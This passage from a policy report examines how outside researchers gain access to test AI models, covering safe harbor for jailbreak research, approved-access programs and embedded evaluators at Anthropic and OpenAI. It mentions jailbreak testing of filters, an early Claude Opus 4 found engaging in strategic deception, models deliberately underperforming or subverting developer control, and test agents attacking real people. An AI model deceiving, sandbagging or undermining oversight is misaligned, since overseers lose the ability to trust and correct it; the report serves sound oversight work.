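The 2024 proposal extends the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to any unwanted model behavior. The student would qualify if she designed the study to avoid harm and intended the results mainly to improve safety. Her form, her prompts and a timely report to the company would all be evidence of this.

The "minimally required" rule in Anthropic's disclosure policy would be a problem for a researcher studying whether a filter fails more often in Twi than in English. One successful jailbreak in Twi proves that the filter can fail, but comparing failure rates takes many more attempts. With 20 prompts in each language, failure rates of 5% and 15% would mean one failure and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rule makes sense for website flaws, where one demonstration is usually enough, but it would stop this study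 before it produced a useful result.

If a researcher and the company disagree, HackerOne advises them to try to reach agreement and otherwise look to best practices and standards, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. A company that has already closed the researcher's account can leave it closed, so a stalemate favors the company. The independent reviewer that Longpre and colleagues recommend would therefore make a practical difference.

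#### Tests that harm someone

The student's test produces text that she can keep private. The main danger is that she publishes a working jailbreak or a usable recipe, which the disclosure rules address. Testing an agent with internet access is riskier. The UK AI Security Institute's agents attacked real people, although the institute did not intend them to. A safe harbor that judged good faith only by intentions would protect careless testers as well as careful ones.

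The Justice Department's definition is stricter because it also requires researchers to design their work to avoid harm. Someone who leaves a hacking agent online unsupervised should fail that test regardless of intent. A company's promise binds only the company, so the agent's victims could still sue the tester. This is a reason to prefer company promises to a broad law that would also take away the victims' claims.

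#### Reversing a wrongful ban

If a classifier closed the student's account after 2,500 prompts despite her form, she could appeal under the 2024 plan, ideally to an impartial reviewer, and the company could ask her department whether it supported the work. The plan's suggested time limit is about 30 days. Some banned users have waited longer, but OpenAI restored log4j's account in 11 days.

The wait is also long enough to ruin the study, because if the company changes its filters in the meantime, the remaining 3,500 prompts will test a different configuration and the researcher will have to start again.

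The plan allows a company to suspend a registered account before contacting the researcher's institution. For a text-only study, it would be better to contact the institution first. The company could pause the registered key, ask the researcher about anything that didn't match the form, and decide within a few working days whether to suspend the account. It could still act immediately if an agent was attacking a real system or somebody seemed to have stolen the key.

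#### The cost of review

A rough estimate suggests that companies can afford to examine every project. If 2,000 projects register with a company each year, each form takes an hour to check, and a tenth of the projects lead to disputes that take ten hours each, the total is 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. Biology projects would need expensive specialists, and false registrations would add work. But Anthropic already receives hundreds of thousands of appeals in half a year, so even several times this amount of work would be a small addition to its workload.

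The burden could be harder to bear for the universities and nonprofits that vouch for researchers. Longpre and colleagues expect them to help in return for wider access, but a small university would need staff who could judge a jailbreak study, and it would be blamed for mistakes. Companies that want its help may have to pay for the review, which would make the reviewers less independent.

### What a protected account does not provide

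An effective safe harbor would give this student nearly everything she needs. Anthropic's lowest standard tier would let her send 6,000 short prompts within minutes. If each prompt and its answer together used 1,500 tokens, at about $15 per million tokens, the test would cost about $135. She doesn't need a special version of the model because she wants to test the public configuration.

Someone re-running a published coding benchmark would gain much less. That work usually complies with the usage policy already, so the main benefit would be a faster remedy for mistaken bans. A safe harbor would not raise the account's spending limit, pay for the run or give an outsider access to Mythos 5.

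A biosecurity researcher who wants to measure what a model knows with its filters off has the same problem, because a protected account still has the filters. Longpre and colleagues say that if companies also offer earlier, deeper or subsidized access, the technical safe harbor is a precondition for wider participation. A company could keep both safe-harbor promises in full without offering any of this access.

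## Trials of vetted access for selected evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly kept their public limits in place and made exceptions for people they approve. Some approved researchers get only free API credit. Others get a version of a model without its usual filters, and in late 2026 both companies gave a few evaluators desks in their offices and access to unreleased models. Evaluators with deeper access can answer questions that outsiders can't, but fewer people can check their answers.

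### Credits for approved researchers

Both companies run programs that give API credits to researchers whose projects they approve. Credits help most with benchmark re-runs, where cost is usually a bigger obstacle than the rate limit. For example, at least 13 of the 17 Terminal-Bench runs with costs listed on the public leaderboard cost no more than $1,000 each, so a $1,000 grant would cover any one of them. The same grant would cover only a fortieth of the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on their much larger study. Researchers with credits still get the public model with its filters on, so anyone who can pay can repeat their tests.

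Applicants have little information about their chances. The campaigners for a safe harbor reported in 2024 that contacts at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its program. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's work with invited testers but gives no figures for applications, refusals or waiting times. Waiting times matter because models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within ten weeks of Fable 5.1, so a researcher who waited three months for credits to check the Fable 5.1 scores would get them after Fable 5.2 was out.

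### Models with the filters off

Other programs let approved users do work that the public filters block. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is for security professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to a Mythos model to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic also accepts applications for access to Mythos from organizations that work in biology.

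These programs mainly serve people who want to use the restricted abilities rather than measure them. A bank that uses Mythos to search its own code for flaws has little reason to check Anthropic's test scores. An approved security lab could try to repeat a cybersecurity score that Anthropic reports only for Mythos, if its agreement let it run the test and publish the result. But someone who compares how well the public filters work in different languages does not obviously qualify for any of these programs.

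Evaluators usually get restricted models through separate agreements. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model and let those working on cybersecurity and biology test it with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's raw chain of thought, its full step-by-step reasoning, which can show that a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI separately asked a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version that answers even harmful requests, and to judge how much it would help a novice.

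OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review a test rather than run it. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained one to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy. Few groups outside the major labs could afford to repeat this. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and results, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. The reviewers improved the test but didn't replicate it, because they relied on OpenAI's runs.

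Outside assessors who get this access sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, confidential information includes the outputs of any model that the public can't use at the time of publication. If a biosecurity group found that a version without filters outperformed human virologists, it would need written permission to publish the finding even after the filtered version went on sale, because OpenAI would probably never release the unfiltered one. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model may no longer be available.

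For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

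Evaluators approved by companies have still published unfavorable findings. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments for companies' system cards between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue goals of their own, reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Published findings can't show what Apollo left out, but a company that wanted only favorable evaluations would probably not have kept inviting Apollo.

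### Why evaluators wanted to move inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and an evaluator can't learn about these procedures by sending prompts. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognizes a test.

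That is a good argument for examining training and internal use, but independent researchers who study products mostly ask different questions. An embedded evaluator can find out whether OpenAI's monitors would have noticed a rogue agent, but someone with a customer's account is still best placed to find out whether ChatGPT's filters work for customers in Accra.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. Ten days later OpenAI described what it wanted assessors to do. Much of the work concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants assessors to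 test whether its safeguards survive jailbreaks, using "grey box" access, which usually means partial knowledge of how a system works. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess.

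Six METR employees use Anthropic's laptops, offices and internal tools, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Under the publication terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic decides what falls into each category, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

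Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which showed how much a company can withhold without a veto. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

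For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories it had announced in October. METR could reveal that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Still, no outsider could have produced even a rough estimate from the public API, because the question was about how Anthropic's own staff work.

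### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, nine weeks after Altman's promise. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the most detailed public terms.

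| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior |
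| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR would choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than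 $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If Transluce wants more access, OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This would be the first detailed public record of refusals in one of these programs. Disagreements can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

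Because Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, its public report will cover only models that customers can use, and outsiders could try to repeat some of the tests through the API. They wouldn't have the raw chains of thought, and OpenAI might change the models first, but they could at least check the models' visible behavior. They won't learn from the report whether an unreleased model behaves worse, which is one of the best reasons to give evaluators internal access.

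These terms give evaluators more control over what they write than OpenAI's 2025 agreements did. Under the excerpted terms of those agreements, evaluators needed OpenAI's approval before publishing. Transluce now has editorial control apart from its two restrictions, and Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

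Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding a failed test is unlikely to speak up under these rules.

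Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired in October, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, but he was in a public dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

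Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but he welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements.

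Apollo had agreed to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests could not provoke subversion, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. In its announcement, OpenAI divided the work into two stages. For the first, it promised selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, records of flagged behavior and contact with researchers.

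Chen's phrase "initial access" could mean that OpenAI planned to start with a small part and add the rest later. But even the first stage was supposed to cover more than one model. If Meinke's description is accurate, the offer was narrower than the announcement and would make most of the assessment impossible. Records from part of one training run might help test the claim about training, but they can't show whether other models misbehaved while OpenAI's staff were using them.

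Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, describing the access as "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Apollo had already said that the pilot's original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It had accepted them anyway, probably because some access seemed better than none, and because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain the limits publicly.

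Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement and a list of what OpenAI has provided. The talks were continuing on December 5, so OpenAI may still widen the access. The episode shows that the right to speak publicly has some value, since the complaint drew a response from senior people at OpenAI. Under a contract with confidential terms, like those in the 2025 excerpts, Apollo might have had to choose between keeping quiet and withdrawing.

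### Four ways to test a model

The table compares these arrangements with an ordinary API account and with the protected accounts that safe-harbor campaigners want.

| | Public API | Protected account | Vetted access to restricted models | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a published benchmark | Yes, if the company tested the public configuration | Same as the public API | Also scores for restricted models, if the agreement allows it | Yes, and can inspect the company's own runs |
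| Measuring an unreported capability | Yes, except where filters interfere | Same as the public API | Yes, including in biology or cybersecurity | Yes, including in unreleased models, within the agreed scope |
| Probing safeguards | Possible in practice, but usually against the contract | Yes | Yes, with filters on and off | Yes, including internal monitoring, within the agreed scope |
| Who can repeat the result | Anyone who can pay, while the configuration lasts | Anyone for benchmarks, and other protected researchers for safeguard tests | Other organizations the company approves | Another team the company lets in |
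| Who can end the access | The company | The company, but with an appeal | The company | The company, within the terms of the agreement |

The company can end the access in every column, but the number of people who could then take over the work changes from left to right. Thousands of others can run a public benchmark if OpenAI bans one researcher who is running it, but if OpenAI ends Apollo's pilot, nobody outside the company can finish the work unless OpenAI invites another team.

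Evaluators also need more than permission to repeat a result. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. She added that testing a model without the harness its users run can mislead, EconoTimes reports. An embedded evaluator can solve the last problem by using the company's harness, but readers elsewhere still need to know what that harness does.

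Evaluators could make findings from inside a company more trustworthy by running the same test on a restricted model and a public one. An evaluator at Anthropic could measure Mythos and Fable on coding tasks that the filters don't affect, then publish the tasks, the settings and both scores. Outsiders could repeat the Fable test. A match wouldn't prove that the Mythos score was right, but it would make a mistake in the method less likely. This works for benchmarks, but it wouldn't help with METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which has no public counterpart.

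### Are the evaluators independent enough?

The harshest criticism of the Anthropic arrangement came before it began. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that bank supervisors work for the state and can have people punished, while METR's staff can be "kicked out" if they annoy Anthropic. Gyges argues that the comparison gives a small private group the standing of a regulator, and that Anthropic could then use METR's presence to avoid real regulation.

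Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a program at the research institute RAND, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

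The social ties are a reasonable concern, because people tend to give their friends the benefit of the doubt. The funding argument is weaker, since Gyges concedes having no proof that anyone meant the RAND money for METR. METR has also published a finding about Anthropic's rapid acceleration that was inconvenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. Strict rules against social ties would exclude many of the people qualified to do the work, because the field is small and most of its experts have worked with one another.

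METR's small size is a more practical problem. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees in September, so the six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. METR has also taken on an assessment at OpenAI and plans a second. If METR tends to overlook a problem, the evaluations at both companies may miss it.

A small team can also have a large effect on public debate. NPR reports that METR's November finding raised concern in the field about AI that builds more powerful AI, and that some people called for new regulation. These reactions were based on a few people's reading of evidence that the public mostly can't see. METR may well be right, but a legislator can get a second opinion only if Anthropic lets another team examine the same material.

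More evaluators would help, particularly if companies didn't choose all of them. The European Union's rules on social media data already let a national regulator approve researchers. A similar body could assign evaluators to AI companies and require a company to give a reason before removing one. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish its ideas for government backing by mid-December, covering who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and how they would stay independent. Government funding would make the evaluators less dependent on Anthropic, but the company could still end their work unless the law guaranteed their access.
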